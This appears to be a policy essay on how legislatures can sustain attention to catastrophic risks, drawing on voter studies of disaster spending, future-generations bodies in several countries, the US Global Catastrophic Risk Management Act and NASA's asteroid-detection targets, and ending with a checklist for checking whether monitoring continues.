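Politicians often assume that voters won't thank them for preventing a disaster. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this by matching federal disaster spending in about 3,100 American counties with how those counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. They compared each county with itself over time, so that lasting differences between counties could not distort the result, and allowed for national swings.

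When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person over the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, even when projects began and ended within one presidential term, so successors getting the credit wasn't the only reason.

Voters rewarded relief payments to individuals, but not relief that helped a whole community, such as money for clearing debris. Most preparedness spending also helps whole communities, which may be part of the reason voters reward it so little.

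Yet preparedness was good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each extra $1 spent on it prevented $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle. Including later cycles brought the total to about $15, assuming a 4% interest rate and protection that loses 6% of its value each year. Given the study's margin of error, the return within one cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average, and the next project might do less good if officials had already chosen the best ones. But even the low figure exceeds the cost, and from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

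### Whether voters would pay for prevention

Election results can't show whether voters dislike prevention or just never hear about it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, think the second is more likely. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Support for prevention was still strong in a second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent.

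Survey respondents also considered imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending, or had declined to do so. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. However, respondents learned about the prevention from the survey, and real voters seldom get such a clear account of it.

Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes, since it is easy to support something in a survey. Between 1990 and 2022, American state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to disaster preparedness to voters at general elections. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. Eleven measures are too few to show that preparedness is especially popular, but they are decent evidence that voters don't reject it when it is on the ballot.

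Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median person gave 48% to preparedness, a far larger share than the federal government did. People who first read that preparedness greatly reduces damage gave it about $5 million more on average. Those who had lived through a disaster didn't favor preparedness any more than others did, so a legislature can't count on the next disaster to change voters' minds.

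Trust also affects whether voters support a tax rise, because the tax is certain but the benefit depends on future politicians spending the money as promised. *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2015) describes an experiment in which Americans considered a higher fuel tax to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher if local governments or the Army's engineers would manage the work than if Congress would. In other experiments, putting the money in a separate fund for one purpose also raised support, but giving budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials had little effect.

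Politicians may be misjudging how much their voters care about the long term. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2024), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, gave more than 1,500 elected politicians a choice between short-term and long-term solutions to a local problem. The politicians' beliefs about voters' time horizons strongly predicted their choices, but the nearness of the next election did not. Longer terms of office might therefore help less than showing politicians what their voters want, though the survey can't prove that the beliefs caused the choices.

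Most of this research concerns floods, storms and roads, which people already understand. Nobody has shown that voters would reward a government for preventing a loss of control over AI. A committee could still apply the findings at little expense by publicising what its measures are for, keeping the money for them in a separate fund and choosing an agency that people trust to spend it.

### Other reasons attention lapses

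When prevention succeeds, there is no disaster to show that it was needed. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January, and people still argue about whether the work averted a disaster or the danger was never very great. A committee can reduce this problem by publishing a forecast of what would happen without a measure before the measure starts. Later reviewers could then compare the forecast with what happened.

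False alarms damage the credibility of later warnings. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. Some of them developed a rare form of paralysis, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a higher share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate, a fairly typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

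Most warnings of extreme risks will not be followed by a disaster, even when the people who issue them have estimated the risk correctly. If a committee issues a warning whenever the chance of a disaster reaches 5%, there is a 60% chance that no disaster will follow any of the first ten warnings. The committee should therefore publish the probability with each warning, so that people can judge its record fairly.

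Funding for work on a risk often ends while the risk remains. An American programme called PREDICT spent ten years looking for dangerous viruses in animals. Its main funding ended in September 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases of Covid-19. The British government's 2025 spending review set most departments' day-to-day budgets for three years, which is long by international standards but short for a laboratory that takes two years to build and staff.

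A committee can also lose most of its members at a single election, along with everything they learned in hearings. At Britain's general election of July 2024, 335 of the 650 MPs elected had never sat in the House of Commons before. Small organisations are even more vulnerable to losing people. The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations lapsed after one employee was absent.

### Institutions that were meant to look further ahead

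Several countries have tried to solve these problems by creating a body to think about the future. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024) write in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* that politicians tend to abolish such bodies when they have enough power to change decisions, and that the ones politicians tolerate may be too weak to protect anybody.

Israel's Commission for Future Generations, created in 2001, is the clearest example of the first problem. It could give opinions on bills in 12 policy areas, propose its own bills and, in effect, veto legislation. Its founding documents mentioned dangers from genetic engineering, and it was the only body in the comparison with an explicit concern for risks from technology. Members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, complained about its cost and its power to interfere in their work. When the first commissioner's five-year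 term ended, they didn't appoint another.

Hungary created its commissioner's post in 2008. The commissioner could call for an end to activities that damaged the environment, and handled more than 200 substantive cases a year. About four years later, a new government merged the post with those of other commissioners and cut its powers and budget.

Finland's parliament chose a much weaker body. Its Committee for the Future has 17 MPs and four clerks, and doesn't examine bills or budgets. It began as a temporary committee in 1993, during a severe recession that had taken the country by surprise (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2020, *Encouraging a longer time horizon*). Some MPs thought it unnecessary, but parliament made it permanent in 2000. Its main duty is to draft parliament's response to a report on the future that the government produces once every four-year term, and it chooses the rest of its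 work itself.

This freedom leaves the committee with an awkward choice. Koskimaa and Raunio point out that if it takes up contentious subjects such as immigration, its members may divide along party lines as they do elsewhere. If it keeps to subjects on which everyone agrees, the rest of parliament may stop noticing it. Tynkkynen wrote as the committee's vice-chair, in *Resources are scant, but with the right tools we can tackle short-termism*, that some MPs considered it second tier and most citizens didn't know what it did.

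*A More Future-Oriented Legislature?* (Hanretty and Koskimaa, 2025) measured the committee's effect on its members by comparing their speeches in the main chamber before, during and after their time on it. Membership added about one sentence about the future in every 300, or one every 15 speeches if each speech has 20 sentences. The committee may also have effects that speeches don't show, since former members have gone on to lead the government. It still monitors new technology, and in 2026 it published *Societal transformations 2026* (Björkroth, Linturi and colleagues, 2026), which examines 100 technologies that could bring radical change by 2045.

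Wales has tried something in between. A 2015 law requires public bodies to consider people's long-term well-being, and created a Future Generations Commissioner to advise them and review their work. A public body must take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or decides on another course. This duty is weaker than the one Jones and colleagues describe, in which bodies must follow the recommendations. Public bodies must also publish their responses, which makes it hard to ignore a recommendation without the public being able to see it.

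In 2019 the Welsh first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected a new motorway near Newport that would have cost about £1.4 billion, although the inspector at a public inquiry had recommended it. Wales's first future generations commissioner, Sophie Howe, had campaigned against the road. Drakeford cited both the cost and the environmental damage, so Howe can claim some influence but not full credit. The office has had a second commissioner since 2023. It has done much less on extreme technological risks, and the UK government holds many of the relevant powers.

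A legislature may close an advisory body even if it has little power, as happened to the US Office of Technology Assessment. Congress created the office in 1972 to study technical questions for its committees. It could not block or delay anything, and its board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. By the 1990s it had about 200 staff and cost around $22 million a year. It studied subjects such as the effects of nuclear war and the spread of biological weapons. Its 1983 study of lie detectors found little scientific support for using them to screen employees, and Congress banned most private employers from using them in 1988.

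Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own budget, and in 1995 they closed its Office of Technology Assessment. Critics had complained that the office's studies took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it still exists legally but has no staff or funding. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, set up a new team to do similar work.

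The table compares these bodies with two British ones that appeared earlier.

| Body | Powers | Resources | Clearest effect on a decision | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Responds to government reports; no role in bills or budgets | 17 MPs, four clerks | None clearly shown | Permanent since 2000 |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Advises and reviews; public bodies must respond | Roughly £1.5 million a year at first | Contributed to the rejection of a motorway | Second commissioner took office in 2023 |
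| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Could propose bills and, in effect, veto them | Small staff | None clearly shown | Lapsed after one five-year term |
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Studies only | About $22 million a year | Helped the case for limits on lie detectors | Lost its funding in 1995 |
| All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations | No formal powers | £63,500 for 13 months, from charities | May have helped to bring about the Lords inquiry | Lapsed, then restarted in 2025 |
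| House of Lords committee on extreme risks | Took evidence and made recommendations | A handful of officials | Contributed to changes in the risk register | Ended when it reported in 2021 |

The six cases suggest that a body is more likely to survive if members of several parties have worked on it and would miss it, though six cases are too few to prove this and the countries differ in many other ways. The Welsh rule on published responses looks like the easiest power to copy. It requires ministers to explain themselves but doesn't stop them from governing, so they have less reason to abolish the body that holds it.

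A public body with no basis in law depends on the goodwill of ministers. The British Sustainable Development Commission had no such basis and often disagreed with government policy, and in 2010 ministers decided to abolish it. Jones and colleagues report that this made Welsh politicians more aware of how fragile such bodies are.

A legislature could sensibly monitor extreme technological risks through a permanent cross-party committee with its own technical staff and a legal right to a published response from ministers. Giving the committee a veto would probably make it more likely to be abolished early. It would still need funding that a future majority could remove only by a separate vote, since the American case shows that a law achieves little without such funding.

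### What the US catastrophic-risk Act has produced

A legislature can also require the government to keep monitoring a risk. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 set out a sequence of tasks for the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

1. They assess the risks and report to Congress. The U.S. Code gives a deadline of one year from 23 December 2022 for the first of these ten-yearly reports.
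2. They add an annex to the federal government's emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe.
3. Within a year of adding the annex, the department leads a national exercise to test the strategy.
4. They tell Congress how the exercise went, what gaps remain and what further powers agencies need.

The sequence is well chosen because each task produces something the next one needs, but a delay in one task can hold up all the later ones. The deadline for the exercise depends on when officials finish the annex, so if they never finish it, the exercise has no deadline.

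The first report was late. Pielke dates its publication to about two weeks before 13 November 2024, some ten months after the deadline.

That assessment is the only one of the four products that is clearly public. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of the new annex, an exercise to test it or a report to Congress on the results. Officials may have done some of this work privately, and FEMA already had plans for particular emergencies such as nuclear incidents. But four years after the Act became law, an ordinary member of Congress could not easily tell whether the United States has the strategy the Act requires. The four committees that received the assessment could find out by asking the Secretary for the dates of the annex and the exercise.

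The apparent lack of progress probably has several causes. The original bill would have created a committee of officials from across the government to assess the risks and plan the response, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254*. The final Act gave the task to two officials who already had many other duties. The bill also came without guaranteed money. The Congressional Budget Office found that it would not affect direct spending, the kind that doesn't need yearly approval, and did not estimate the cost of carrying it out. That cost would have to come out of annual budgets, where it would compete with spending on hurricanes and wildfires.

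A new administration took office less than three months after the assessment came out. In March 2025 President Trump ordered that responsibility for disaster preparedness shift towards state and local governments. The next assessment under the Act is not due until December 2033, so the timetable does not require the new administration, or the one after it, to look at the subject again.

### A mandate with a number

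Congress's instructions on asteroids were much more specific. In 1998 NASA agreed with Congress to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years. It met that target in about 2011, a few years late. In 2005 Congress had already passed a law requiring NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020.

NASA fell far short of the second target, finding only about 40% of the asteroids by the deadline. The roughly $4 million a year that Posner had criticised was far too little to pay for the telescopes the search needed. NASA now plans to launch a space telescope designed for the search in 2027, seven years after the deadline.

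Yet this failure was more useful than the uncertainty over the catastrophic-risk Act, because anyone could compare 40% with 90% and see how far behind NASA was. In 2014 NASA's inspector general warned that the agency would miss the deadline and criticised the way it ran the programme. By then the search budget had risen to about $40 million, and in 2016 NASA created an office for planetary defence. The target didn't produce the money by itself, but it gave people who wanted more funding a precise argument.

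Asteroids are an unusually easy risk to keep attention on across elections. No company loses business when someone finds one. Astronomers can estimate how many there are, and the total barely changes, so they can report what percentage has been found. There is no equivalent percentage for the risk of an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI.

A legislature can still set numerical targets for the work of reducing those risks. It could require suppliers to screen 95% of orders for synthetic DNA by a given date, or require an outside team to test every AI model above a certain capability before its developer uses it internally. Such targets measure effort rather than safety, and officials may meet them in ways that achieve little. A committee should choose targets that outsiders can check, and review them every few years.

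### Checking whether a watch is real

Governments seldom announce that they have stopped monitoring a risk. A working group may still officially exist and have a web page even though it hasn't met for a year. Five questions can help a committee find out whether monitoring has stopped.

1. **Who owns the risk?** The answer should be one official who can appear before the committee and explain what has happened since the last hearing. If the answer is a group of departments, the committee should ask which of them would take the blame.
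2. **What is the latest estimate, and when did officials make it?** A range is enough, provided it states the period it covers and appears beside the previous estimate. An estimate from two years ago may be fine for asteroids but not for AI.
3. **Where is the money?** The work should have its own line in the budget, covering at least as many years as the plan. If it depends on a department's general funds, managers can end it without telling anyone.
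4. **Has anyone tested the plan?** Officials should be able to name the last exercise, what failed and who fixed it. Britain rehearsed a flu pandemic in 2016 and left important lessons unused, so a committee should also ask for evidence that the repairs work.
5. **Did the last warning get a published answer?** Ministers may reject a warning, but they should give reasons within a fixed time, such as 60 days.

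Planetary defence does well on the last two questions. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour, which showed that deflection can work. In February 2025 the estimated chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 briefly rose to 3.1%. Astronomers published new odds as observations came in, and within days the chance was close to zero. Because they had given a probability from the start, few people could fairly accuse them of raising a false alarm.

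The table applies the five questions to three cases, using public information from early December 2026.

| Question | Asteroids (US) | Catastrophic-risk Act (US) | Loss of control over AI (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Yes, NASA's planetary defence office | Two officials with many other duties | The technology department, which keeps the AI risk register |
| Dated estimate | Yes, updated continually | 2024, with few probabilities | None published |
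| Budget line | Yes | None evident | Yes for AISI's research and tests, less clear for emergency response |
| Tested plan | Yes, for deflecting a small asteroid | None published | Preparations announced in October 2026, but no published exercise |
| Published answer to warnings | Yes | None evident | Partly; the Prime Minister responded to AISI's letter but set no timetable for a law |

A poor result doesn't prove that officials are idle, because some of their work may be secret. In that case the committee can ask for the answers in private and publish only whether it received them.

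A clerk should be able to collect the answers in a few days, so a committee can publish them every year. It should also publish them well before an election is due. In May 2024 the British Prime Minister called an early election and Parliament rose two days later, which gave committees little time to prepare anything for their successors.

The legislature's rules could then require the new committee to hold a hearing on the list within six months. Every risk would stay on the list unless the new members voted to remove it, under the same test as before, and published their reasons.
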